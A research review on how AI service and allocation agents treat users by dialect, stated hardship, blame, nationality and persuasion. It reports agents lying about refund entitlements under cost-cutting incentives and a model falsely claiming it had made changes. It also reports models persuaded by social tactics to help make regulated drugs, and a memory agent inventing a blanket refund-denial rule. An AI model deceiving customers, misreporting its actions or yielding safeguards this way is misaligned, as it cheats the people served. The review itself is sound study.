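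One likely cause is that models are trained on little African American English. It makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets, according to figures in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models it tested tended to switch to standard English when continuing a text in African American English.

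Most of these studies measure what a model associates with a dialect, which may not affect what it grants. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, 2025) comes closer to customer service. It found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gave worse answers to questions in minority dialects of English, especially when the questions contained typing errors. The study measured the quality of answers, not refunds.

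In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave real people instructions for four tasks each from the retail part of *τ-bench*, such as returning an order. The participants carried out the tasks by chatting with a shop's agent that ran on GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks that passed under the benchmark's usual scoring.

| US participants | Standard American English speakers | African American Vernacular English speakers |
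|---|---|---|
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |

The overall gap of 11.2 points remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, but only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part. Among younger participants, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between those of the two American groups, and the differences between countries could be due to chance.

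The agent most often failed by taking the right action but getting a detail wrong, such as one item in a return. This happened in 39.0 per cent of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2 per cent with speakers of standard American English. These mistakes affect things customers are entitled to, so they may do more harm than a slightly smaller goodwill credit.

The gap is over 20 times as large as any of Priest's held-out gaps in payments, but the two aren't directly comparable. Priest's rewrites were supposed to keep the facts constant, whereas these participants chose what to tell the agent. Some of the gap may come from what people said rather than their dialect. When Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with people, they attributed 62 per cent of the failures mainly to the user, who had, for example, given ambiguous or incomplete instructions.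 The researchers also recruited white speakers of standard English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so differences other than dialect could play a part. Even so, an agent that works well only for people who give complete, precise instructions serves some customers worse than others.

Tests with simulated customers would probably miss much of this. The simulated users in the same study used polite expressions such as "please" in 39 per cent of their messages, compared with 20 per cent for real people. They also asked questions roughly twice as often.

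### Knowing the rules

Customers who know a company's rules may also be harder to mislead. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests this with agents that have a reason to misstate what customers are owed. In its refund cases, a customer closing an account with an imaginary shop is owed a refund to the original payment card. A private note says the shop is under heavy pressure to cut cash refunds and instructs the agent to avoid giving one by any means available in the conversation, without mentioning lying.

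The researchers tested 18 models in eight kinds of service, including airline refunds, rental deposits and insurance claims. Before each conversation, they asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was owed. They counted only the cases it answered correctly, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for deception.

With the incentive, agents across all models made false claims in about a quarter of the cases where the customer was owed something. Without it, the rate was no higher than 2.1 per cent for any model with a reported figure. Even with the incentive, GPT-5.5 made no false claims and Claude Opus 4.8 made almost none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of cases. In one refund case, Llama-3.1-8B made up a rule that customers closing their accounts receive store credit, and the simulated customer didn't notice.

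GPT-4o mini played customers who could all look up the policy and their own record but started with different levels of trust in the agent. Trusting customers generally took the agent's word, while sceptical ones often checked the policy before agreeing. The researchers don't report results separately for customers who looked up the policy, so trust is the closest available substitute. The table covers the 11 models that lied often enough for a useful comparison.

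| | Trusting customers | Sceptical customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a false claim | about 38% | about 38% |
| False claims the customer detected | 32% | 72% |
| False claims that succeeded | 58% | 18% |

The agents lied equally often to both groups, but sceptical customers caught far more of the lies. Multiplying the first row by the last gives the share of cases in which a lie succeeded, roughly 22 of every 100 with trusting customers and 7 of every 100 with sceptical ones.

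Looking up the policy may not be the only reason, because sceptical customers were also told to push back and, in refund cases, not to accept store credit just because it came with a bonus. A lie counted as successful only if the customer failed to detect it, so the success rate may also make sceptical customers look better off than they were. It would not include a customer who caught the agent lying but still left without a refund.

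Knowing the policy probably did help, because most of the lies were about policy. The researchers classified 4,000 lies, including some from agents they had explicitly told to deceive. In every kind of service except debt collection, between 82 and 96 per cent of the lies misstated a rule, which anyone with the policy on screen can check. A vague idea of the rules offers less protection. The trusting customers in the refund cases might remember that refunds usually go back to the card and ask once why this one couldn't, but their instructions inclined them to accept any reasonable-sounding answer.

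Informed customers can also get more from a completely honest agent. In *τ-bench*, for example, airline passengers get compensation only if they ask for it. Customers can't benefit like this from a rule they can't see. If the lamp shop publishes its rule on delivery fees but keeps the goodwill clause in the agent's instructions, Lee could use the published policy to claim the $6 but wouldn't learn about the $20 from it.

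## Do a sympathetic story or a stated identity change who is helped?

Suppose Morgan adds that the late lamp was for a father recovering from eye surgery. Unlike a change of writing style, this gives the agent a new claim about the case. If the claim is true, the delay did more harm, which is a proper reason to pay more under the shop's clause about "a significant impact". But the agent can't check it, because the shop's database holds only the delivery dates. Morgan may have made it up, and Lee may have a sick father but not have mentioned him.

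The complaint simulations by Ng and colleagues don't test invented hardship, because each simulated customer drew on a fixed account of what had happened. Experiments on dividing aid don't test lying either, but they measure how much a model gives in response to different stories.

### What blame costs an applicant

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on appeals for financial help. Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand after studying 1.3 million campaigns on GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site. The appeals cover 15 situations, five each about medical costs, rent and education. Each situation has five versions, which differ only in how the need arose. One applicant, for example, has no working car, has lost most of their shifts and is two months behind on rent.

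| Cause of the need | What the applicant says about the car |
|---|---|
| None given | They have been without reliable transport |
| Outside cause | An accident badly damaged it |
| Own choice | They put off having the engine checked, and it broke down |
| Stigmatised cause | They got a DUI (a drink- or drug-driving offence) and had an accident |
| Stigmatised cause with a remedy | The same, but they take responsibility and have started counselling |

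In the main test, a model divided $10,000 among five versions of one story, so an equal split would give each $2,000. On average, the models gave applicants with an outside cause $469 more than those who had made a bad choice, who in turn got $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause. Stating a remedy, such as counselling, added $795 on average. One model, Grok 4.20, added $3,508, and without it the average would be about $590.

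The same order appeared whether the models ranked the appeals or rated them one at a time. The gaps between versions were widest in some of the largest models, averaging 1.3 standard deviations for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.6, compared with less than 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

These figures measure the effect of blame but not of the type of need. Every group of competing appeals came from a single category, so no model had to choose between one person's medical costs and another's rent.

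### Names and nationality

Lukk also used names to signal each applicant's race and gender. When the appeals in a group differed only in the names, most models gave everyone the same amount. They almost never split the money equally when only the cause of the need differed, and gave less to applicants who were to blame for their need. The equal treatment across names may not hold when the comparison is less obvious.

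The names mattered more when each applicant also had a different story. The average gap between white applicants and other groups rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women from $25 to $102. These averages ignore which group was favoured, so chance differences raise them instead of cancelling out. Lukk suggests the models may recognise identical appeals as a test of bias. If so, an operator that tests its agent with side-by-side requests that differ only in the name could miss some of the bias.

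A stated nationality had much larger effects in a study where the model could help only one person. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five models played a professor who received two requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. One requester came from the Global North (mostly rich countries) and the other from the Global South (mostly poorer ones). The researchers paired each of 32 northern countries with each of 80 southern ones and presented every pair in both orders.

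GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the southern requester. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n, usually chose the northern one. Either group could have been responding to the region itself or to how rich the country was. AlDahoul and colleagues could separate the two because their list of southern countries includes some rich ones, such as Qatar and Singapore. For each model they fitted the equation

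ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*S*/*N*) + *c* × order

where *P* is the chance of choosing the southern requester, and *S* and *N* are the two countries' GDP per person. When the countries are equally rich, *S*/*N* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the *b* term disappears. The order term is +½ or −½, depending on which requester the prompt lists first, and averages out. What remains is *a*, which gives the model's preference for the region apart from income.

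| Model | Chance of choosing the southern requester, all pairs | The same, if both countries were equally rich |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n | 11% | 11–13% |

The large models therefore favoured the South mostly because its countries were poorer. If a southern country were ten times richer, a 90 per cent chance of being chosen would fall to about 50 per cent. Income had little effect on the small models, which favoured the North even when the two countries were equally rich. The equal-income figures depend partly on the fitted curve, because the southern country was richer in only 6.3 per cent of pairs. In those pairs, the three large models chose the southern requester 38 to 44 per cent of the time, which fits the estimates.

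A country's income is a rough guide to one person's need. A professor at a well-funded institute in Rwanda may have better access to journals than a student at a poor college in Portugal. Claude refused to choose in only 3.3 per cent of its answers, usually saying that going by nationality alone would be discriminatory. It refused more often when the northern requester came first (5.7 per cent) than when the southern one did (1.0 per cent), so it did not apply this principle consistently.

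In a second test, the models chose among an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor from the same country. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions. Claude preferred PhD candidates for articles and datasets but tenured professors for the CV. The descriptions gave the PhD candidate an advantage, because that requester was "conducting dissertation research" while the two senior requesters gave no purpose. The models cited the dissertation in 89 per cent of their reasons for choosing PhD candidates. Having a purpose wasn't enough on its own, since the undergraduate also had a project but was seldom chosen.

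These preferences appeared only because the model had to turn somebody down. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request, whatever the country. The results therefore apply more directly to a hardship fund that can't pay everyone than to a shop's agent, which handles one customer at a time. The shop's agent could still give customers different amounts, but the pilot didn't test that.

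### Ranking homeless households

Public agencies already have to decide which applicants to help first. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used confidential records from St. Louis, where homeless people answer a long questionnaire about their housing, health and safety. The city turns the answers into a vulnerability score that caseworkers are supposed to use when they assign housing.

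To keep the records private, the researchers used two models small enough to run on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They showed each model two households at a time, for about 40 per cent of all possible pairs, and asked which should get the more intensive help. An algorithm combined the answers into a full ranking. The researchers ran this process twice with each model. In the table below, 1 would mean that the two runs produced the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated.

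| Households | Llama's two rankings | DeepSeek's two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A household near the top of one list could easily be near the bottom of the other. Some of the difference may come from which pairs each run happened to compare. But the models also seemed to rely on different answers in each run, and blank answers sometimes moved a household up and sometimes down.

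Neither model's rankings closely matched the city's main vulnerability score. The correlation was between 0.04 and 0.22 for DeepSeek and slightly negative for Llama, which tended to place the households the city considered most vulnerable lower on the list.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the rankings with caseworkers' decisions by calculating how often each ranking placed a household that had received intensive help above one that had not. Random guessing would do so half the time. For single adults, the official score did so 69 per cent of the time, Llama about 62 per cent and DeepSeek about 51 per cent. For families and young people, every ranking, including the official ones, did so only 51 to 57 per cent of the time.

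A model that disagrees with the official score may still be right, because researchers have criticised the score as biased and too simple. Caseworkers' decisions also depend on what housing is free that week. The disagreement between two runs of the same model is harder to justify, since the household's needs didn't change.

The team returned to the same records a year later and added patients waiting in an emergency department. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, again used small models: Llama-3-8B, a newer DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-7B. Besides comparing whole rankings, they counted contradictions. A model contradicts itself if it puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. If *T* trios of households form such loops, the coefficient of consistency is

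ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*max

where *T*max is the largest number of loops possible, which is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 for an odd number *n* of households. Five households can form at most five loops, so one loop gives a score of 0.8.

Qwen produced the most repeatable rankings on all four sets of records, although its judgments contradicted each other most on three of them. Llama's judgments contradicted each other least on all four. Rankings became more repeatable as the number of households grew, because each household was then in more comparisons, but the share of trios that formed loops hardly changed. An agency could therefore get nearly the same list every week from a model whose individual judgments still conflict. If a household is in one of these loops, its place on the list depends partly on how the software breaks the loop.

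### How the operator puts the question

The wording of the instructions can change how much a story is worth. Lukk repeated part of the aid test with a few words added to the prompt. When the applicants also differed in their circumstances, the typical model gave $165 more to those whose problems had an outside cause than to those who had made a bad choice. The gap rose to $280 when the prompt asked who would benefit most, and to $381 when it asked who was most deserving. The bonus for stating a remedy rose from $100 to $433 and $467, respectively. An operator that tells its agent to help "deserving" customers may therefore lead it to consider whether they are to blame for their problems.

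Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, found that the question can also change which standard a model uses. They told each model it was one of four pirates dividing treasure and showed it its share. Some prompts asked whether the share was acceptable, and others asked whether the model wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate. The researchers counted keeping the share as judging it fair, and compared the models with 150 people who had answered the same questions.

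| | Share judged acceptable | Chose to keep the share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

People were even more sensitive to the question than most of the models were. Smaller changes to the prompt also affected the models, which approved of fewer divisions when it said "fair" instead of "acceptable", or asked about the whole allocation instead of the model's own share. Advanced reasoning models reacted less to the word "fair".

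Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models. The models mostly considered their own gain when asked whether to swap, but when asked whether a share was acceptable, they more often compared it with an equal portion or with what the others had. The pirates had no needs or merits to compare, so the study doesn't show which hardships a model would reward. The results do suggest that a model could give different answers to "Is $6 acceptable for this customer?" and "Should this customer get more than $6?" about the same late lamp.

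### Need, or the right story?

In some ways, the large models chose as a conscientious official would. They favoured requesters from poor countries, and the region made little difference when incomes were equal. People haven't always done as well. AlDahoul and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers emailed academics to ask for datasets. A fictional Pakistani PhD student got more replies when the email placed the student at New York University than at a lower-ranked university in Lahore.

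The aid experiment is harder to explain by need. All five applicants in the rent example are two months behind and facing eviction, so a model that based its decision only on need would have given them the same amount. In surveys in Western countries, the public also rates people as less deserving if they caused their own hardship. The models match public opinion, but an official may have to follow a different rule. On the St. Louis questionnaire, for instance, having ever lost a home because of drinking or drug use counts as a sign of vulnerability, so the same admission that lowered an applicant's share in Lukk's test could raise a person's priority for housing.

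Blame is more clearly relevant to refunds, because the shop owes less if the customer broke the lamp than if the courier did. Priest found that models offered less when a complaint described the problem as the writer's own mistake. But the agent usually has only the customer's word for who broke the lamp.

Applicants can therefore lose money by being honest. In the rent example, the applicant with the DUI and the applicant with an outside cause both describe a car accident. The first could leave out the DUI without lying, and the two appeals would then be almost identical. Across all the situations, the gap between those two kinds of appeal averaged $1,160, more than half of an equal share. An applicant could also add a sentence saying that counselling has begun, and the model can't tell whether it is true.

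A plea can also work when the user states no facts about need. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in size and in one trait, such as being rich or poor, or American or Nigerian. Adding one sentence from the user in favour of a group changed how often the models chose that group by 13 percentage points on average. In one such sentence, the user said only that the choice would make them "really happy". Repeating the test without an added sentence changed the results by about one point.

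Emotional appeals had less effect when the models reasoned before answering. About 18 per cent of the clear effects went against the group the user had favoured, so pleading isn't a reliable tactic. When a sentence backfired with GPT-5.2 and the researchers asked about it, the model usually recognised the attempt to influence it but denied any effect. Asking the agent therefore won't tell an operator whether a sad story changed a decision.

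These experiments are consistent with AI models responding to whatever details about need, blame and identity appear in the text. This produces good decisions when applicants are candid and equally forthcoming, but it also rewards people who know which details help and which to leave out. The small models favoured the Global North almost regardless of income, so the details that help an applicant may have nothing to do with need.

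### What checking the facts would change

A claim of hardship becomes weaker evidence as more customers make it falsely. Suppose 1,000 customers of the lamp shop get late parcels and 200 of them suffer real hardship. If 180 of those say so, and 80 of the other 800 falsely claim hardship, then 69 per cent of the claims are true. If customers learn that claiming hardship gets them a $20 credit, and half of the 800 now claim it, only 31 per cent are true. The shop then spends $11,600 on credits, of which $8,000 goes to people who made up their story. The 20 customers who suffered hardship but didn't mention it still get no credit.

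Checking people's claims would remove the reward for inventing a hardship and replace guesses based on identity with facts about the person. An agent that could see a requester's own access to journals wouldn't need to guess it from their country. An applicant who admitted to a DUI would no longer lose money to one who hid it. But both applicants might then get less, because confirming a DUI doesn't settle whether it should count against them.

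None of these experiments let the model check anything, so the effect of checking is largely untested. The closest evidence comes from a smaller test in *Street-Level AI*. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, chose between households in ten pairs of published profiles. Given only the profiles, a model would favour the more vulnerable household in one pair and the less vulnerable in the next. When Pokharel and colleagues instead gave the models only a statistical forecast of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, each model followed one principle almost every time. All but GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the household at lower risk, although US federal policy tells agencies to consider vulnerability. The forecasts made the models more consistent, but an agency would still need to tell them which households to prioritise.

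Checks also burden applicants. Someone who has just lost a home may have lost the papers that prove it, and a demand for documents can deter people just as a written-complaints-only rule does in Lipsky's example of an agency. Finding a hospital letter may take more effort than a $20 credit is worth, and the customers who send one may again be those with the most time.

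## Do users who set out to manipulate the agent get more?

A customer can lie about the case, for example by inventing a sick father. A customer can also use tactics unrelated to the facts of the case, such as flattering the agent, claiming to be an expert or saying that everyone else got a credit. The largest experiment on these unrelated tactics measured whether models would break their own safety rules, so its results apply only partly to refunds.

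### Seven principles of persuasion

The psychologist Robert Cialdini identified seven principles that make people more likely to agree to a request. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, 2026), which he co-wrote, tests them on language models. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated drugs, a request the models should refuse. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

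For each principle, the researchers wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompts, or 126,000 in all. The models complied at least partially in 35.3 per cent of conversations with the control prompts and 51.3 per cent with the persuasive ones.

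| Principle | What the prompt suggests | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert is asking | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already agreed to something smaller | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user admires the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is short | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57% | 76% |
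| Unity | The person asking is one of the group | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19 to 57 per cent. This 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion, so the setting and format of a request seem to matter at least as much as the social cue. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the effects also depended on how they worded each one. In one example from Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, changing only who was supposedly asking raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6 to 66 per cent, a far larger increase than the average for unity.

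The researchers also picked substances that the models had sometimes, but not always, helped with in a pilot. This left room for persuasion to have an effect, but it means 51.3 per cent is not an estimate of how often these models comply with harmful requests in general.

### The larger effect in 2025

The team's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a much bigger increase, from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent. It used 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model without a reasoning step. Some prompts asked for help with a restricted substance, and others only asked the model to insult the user.

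The researchers changed the model, the requests and the prompts together, so the results do not show that models became less than half as easy to persuade within a year. They attribute the smaller effect to both the newer models and the harder requests; an insult that the user has invited is a much milder thing to ask for. Running the 2025 prompts on the 2026 models would show how much each contributed.

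Newer models sometimes detect manipulation. When they do, compliance falls sharply, Meincke and Shapiro told PsyPost (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*). The researchers had to make their prompts subtler to avoid this. The 16-point increase therefore reflects tactics that experts had refined, and a clumsy attempt might leave a user worse off than a plain request.

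### Why would a model respond to flattery?

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works, but they suggest two causes. Models learn from human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours and go easier on their own group, and may pick up these responses. Developers then train the models further on ratings from people, who tend to reward polite and cooperative answers, and this may also teach the models to give in to social pressure.

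Comparing one model before and after the rating stage would help separate the two explanations. If persuasion already works before the ratings, human text is enough to explain it, but if the effect appears or grows afterwards, the ratings contribute. A more demanding test would be to train a model on text with most examples of deference to experts removed, and see whether appeals to authority became less effective while the other six principles worked as well as before.

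Dolan quotes Meincke and Shapiro as saying that a model is more likely to do something if told that a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This fits the first cause, because human writing contains many examples of people following other people and very few of anyone following a poll of chatbots.

A simpler explanation is that the cues are evidence of the user's purpose. An expert is probably more likely than a stranger to have a legitimate reason for asking, so helping the expert may be sensible, though anybody can exploit this by lying. Giving the same legitimate purpose in both prompts would test this explanation. If the expert's advantage disappeared, it probably came from inferences about purpose rather than from deference.

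### From harmful requests to refunds

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a refund agent's limits usually come from a few sentences in its prompt, which may allow exceptions. A refund also harms nobody in the conversation. These differences suggest that an agent would grant a credit more easily than it would provide a drug recipe, and a medical experiment offers some support for this.

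In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 19 models played an emergency doctor whose simulated patient spent ten exchanges pressing for care that the guidelines advised against. The models' instructions included the guidelines and a request to be empathetic. The models agreed to opioids for back pain in 27.2 per cent of conversations, antibiotics for sinusitis in 37.9 per cent and a CT scan for a headache in 44.0 per cent. GPT-5 never agreed to the opioids or the antibiotics but ordered the scan 52 per cent of the time.

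Peng and colleagues suspect that models resist more when the harm is vivid and immediate than when it is delayed or spread thinly. If so, an unearned $20 credit, whose cost is spread over a shop's other customers, would be even easier to get. Three requests are too few to establish this, and GPT-5 Mini didn't fit the pattern, since it agreed to the opioid request most often.

The patients used five tactics, including fear, insistence and citing research, and each worked between 35 and 39 per cent of the time. The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini gave in to none of their 75 patients, and Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in to all 75. All these models learned from human text, so that text alone can't explain this difference. Every patient applied some pressure, so the study doesn't show how many doctors would have agreed to a plain request.

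Manipulation mostly fails when software checks the disputed fact. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) had seven models act as a support agent that was allowed to change a customer's email address only after the system confirmed the customer's identity. Simulated users claimed authority, cited documents, repeated the demand or said that others agreed. Five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.3 70B, never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each. The very small Ministral 3B made it without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority.

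Yet when Basta and colleagues gave the same models exam-style questions and had users argue for a wrong answer, Llama gave way in at least 96 per cent of conversations. A model can evidently be easy to argue out of a correct answer and still obey a rule whose condition appears in plain text. No such text states whether a late lamp had "a significant impact", so an agent's judgment about a goodwill credit may be as easy to sway as its exam answers.

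*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation. Its agents ruled on refunds and the moderation of forum posts, and had to look up the decisive evidence in order histories, internal notes or user profiles. In a small subset of cases, a user appealed after the decision. Deceptive appeals overturned 60 per cent of a GPT model's correct decisions and 52 per cent of a Gemini model's.

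The success rate of deliberate attacks on customer-service agents also varies widely. In Zhang's *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), it ranged from about 2 to 56 per cent across services and from 6.5 to 26.5 per cent across models.

### What exploitation costs everyone else

Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers, and 2 per cent of them talk its agent into giving them $50 they haven't earned. The shop loses $10,000. If it recovers the money from the other 9,800 customers, each pays about $1.02 extra. In general, if a share *f* of customers each take *x* dollars, everyone else pays *fx*/(1 − *f*). This amount is small when few customers exploit the agent, but it rises to $5.56 if 10 per cent do.

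The shop could instead tighten its rules for everyone. Suppose another 800 customers each have a valid claim to $50, and the stricter rules stop three-quarters of the exploiters but also reject a tenth of the valid claims.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to exploiters | $10,000 | $2,500 | −$7,500 |
| Paid on good claims | $40,000 | $36,000 | −$4,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $38,500 | −$11,500 |

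More than a third of the $11,500 saving in the shop's accounts would come from 80 honest customers, who lose $50 each so that the others can each save less than a dollar. A manager could easily attribute the whole saving to less abuse. If the new rules turned away a fifth of the good claims instead of a tenth, the shop would refuse 160 honest people to stop 150 exploiters. The 50 exploiters who still get through are probably the most practised.

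How the operator words the stricter rules also affects how often agents lie. In the refund-denial experiments in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, some agents lied after reading a private note about cutting costs, and in two-thirds of those conversations they never mentioned the remedy the company owed. When the instructions explicitly told agents to deny the claim and make up a reason, the average rate of lying rose from about a quarter to about 69 per cent, although GPT-5.5 still made no false claims.

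### When honest customers look like manipulators

Because most customers are honest, even a fairly accurate detector of manipulation will mostly flag honest people. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of the 200 exploiters in the example and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,800 customers. It flags 160 exploiters and 490 honest people, so about three-quarters of the customers it flags are honest.

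Honest customers are probably most at risk when their messages happen to resemble the tactics in the persuasion experiments. Someone who is upset may repeat themselves and insist that the matter is urgent. Someone complaining for the first time may start by saying that their sister got a refund last week, which is also an appeal to social proof. A person writing in a second language may copy phrases from a template, seem abrupt, or contradict an earlier message by mistake. If models become less compliant when they detect a tactic, as Meincke and Shapiro describe, these customers could get less than if they had sent only an order number.

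This risk is plausible but has hardly been tested. Meincke and colleagues and the refund-denial experiments used only English prompts, and neither compared native speakers with second-language writers. The dialect gap that Seshadri and colleagues found came mostly from mistakes in the details of a task rather than from suspicion.

Studies of wrongful refusals give mixed results. The five models that never broke Basta and colleagues' verification rule also carried out at least 98 per cent of the requests from verified customers, so resisting manipulation need not mean refusing honest people. Ministral 8B refused 50.4 per cent of verified customers and told another 20.0 per cent that it had made the change when it hadn't. It would still have scored well in an audit that counted only unauthorised changes, which it made in 1.3 per cent of conversations. It also failed the study's basic checks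 when nobody applied pressure, so its refusals probably came from difficulty following the procedure rather than excessive caution.

Honest customers who appealed against a wrong decision, with valid evidence from a third party, fared much worse than deceptive ones in tests by Sakib and colleagues. Three of the four models fully corrected none of their mistakes, and the fourth corrected 11 per cent. Qwen-3 32B often accepted the evidence and admitted its error in the chat, but failed to issue the refund or lift the ban. The gap between honest and deceptive appeals is partly due to the cases themselves, because those an agent gets wrong at first are likely to be harder.

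Telling an agent to be more sceptical can make this worse. Basta and colleagues instructed models to change an answer only if the reason for doing so survived a second check. They then compared *H*, the share of conversations in which the model gave way to a user who was right, with *F*, the share in which it gave way to a user who was wrong. Two formulas from signal detection theory separate good judgment from mere stubbornness:

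*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50 per cent at 0 and 84 per cent at about 1. A higher *d*′ means the model is better at telling users who are right from users who are wrong, and a higher *c* means it is less likely to give in to either.

A hypothetical model that gives way to 79 per cent of users who are right and 21 per cent of those who are wrong would have a *d*′ of 1.6, within the range of the two GPT-6 models in the study, and a *c* of 0. The instruction raised GPT-6 Luna's *c* by 0.82 when users claimed authority, without improving its *d*′. The same change in the hypothetical model would reduce concessions to wrong users to 5 per cent, but also reduce concessions to right users to 49 per cent. With Llama, the instruction reduced concessions to wrong users from 97 to 11 per cent and to right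 users from 99 to 38 per cent.

These users asserted the right answer without giving reasons, so a customer with a photograph of a broken lamp might do better. But many honest customers have no evidence to offer. Insisting more strongly may not help them either, because both GPT-6 models conceded less often as the wording became more forceful. That estimate combines users who were right with users who were wrong, so the effect on honest users alone could differ.

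Agents that keep a memory of past cases could turn suspicion into a standing rule. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for such agents, describes one that reads forum posts about customers who abuse returns, then starts automatically declining requests for a refund without a return from any account with a return rate above 15 per cent. Such a rule would block some people who cheat, but also honest customers who often order shoes in two sizes and return one pair. The example illustrates a risk and doesn't measure how often it happens.

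## What changes when users have AI bargain or write for them?

AI tools can now supply persistence, clear writing and a sense of which details matter, all of which otherwise take time or skill. A chatbot can draft Morgan's three paragraphs, and an agent can haggle, answer a refusal or wait on hold. If everyone had equally good help, Lee might do as well as Morgan. Otherwise, people with better software may gain the advantage that people who argue well have now.

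### Stronger and weaker agents in one market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office spent a week letting Claude models trade belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, at what price, and how their agent should behave, and the answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings on Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees.

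Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees later exchanged real goods to carry out the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, that agents had made in one of the all-Opus markets. They learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after completing a survey.

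Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These are large differences, since the median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

Anthropic estimates each item's price as its usual price, plus $2.68 if Opus is selling and minus $2.45 if Opus is buying. The table applies these adjustments to an item that two Haiku agents would trade for $12.

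| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $12.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $14.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $9.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $12.23 |

The two effects almost cancel out when both sides use Opus, so a better agent gets its owner a better price mainly when the other side has a worse agent.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. They could also see their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance. A customer whose agent handles a refund badly would see only one result, so they would have even less reason to suspect a problem.

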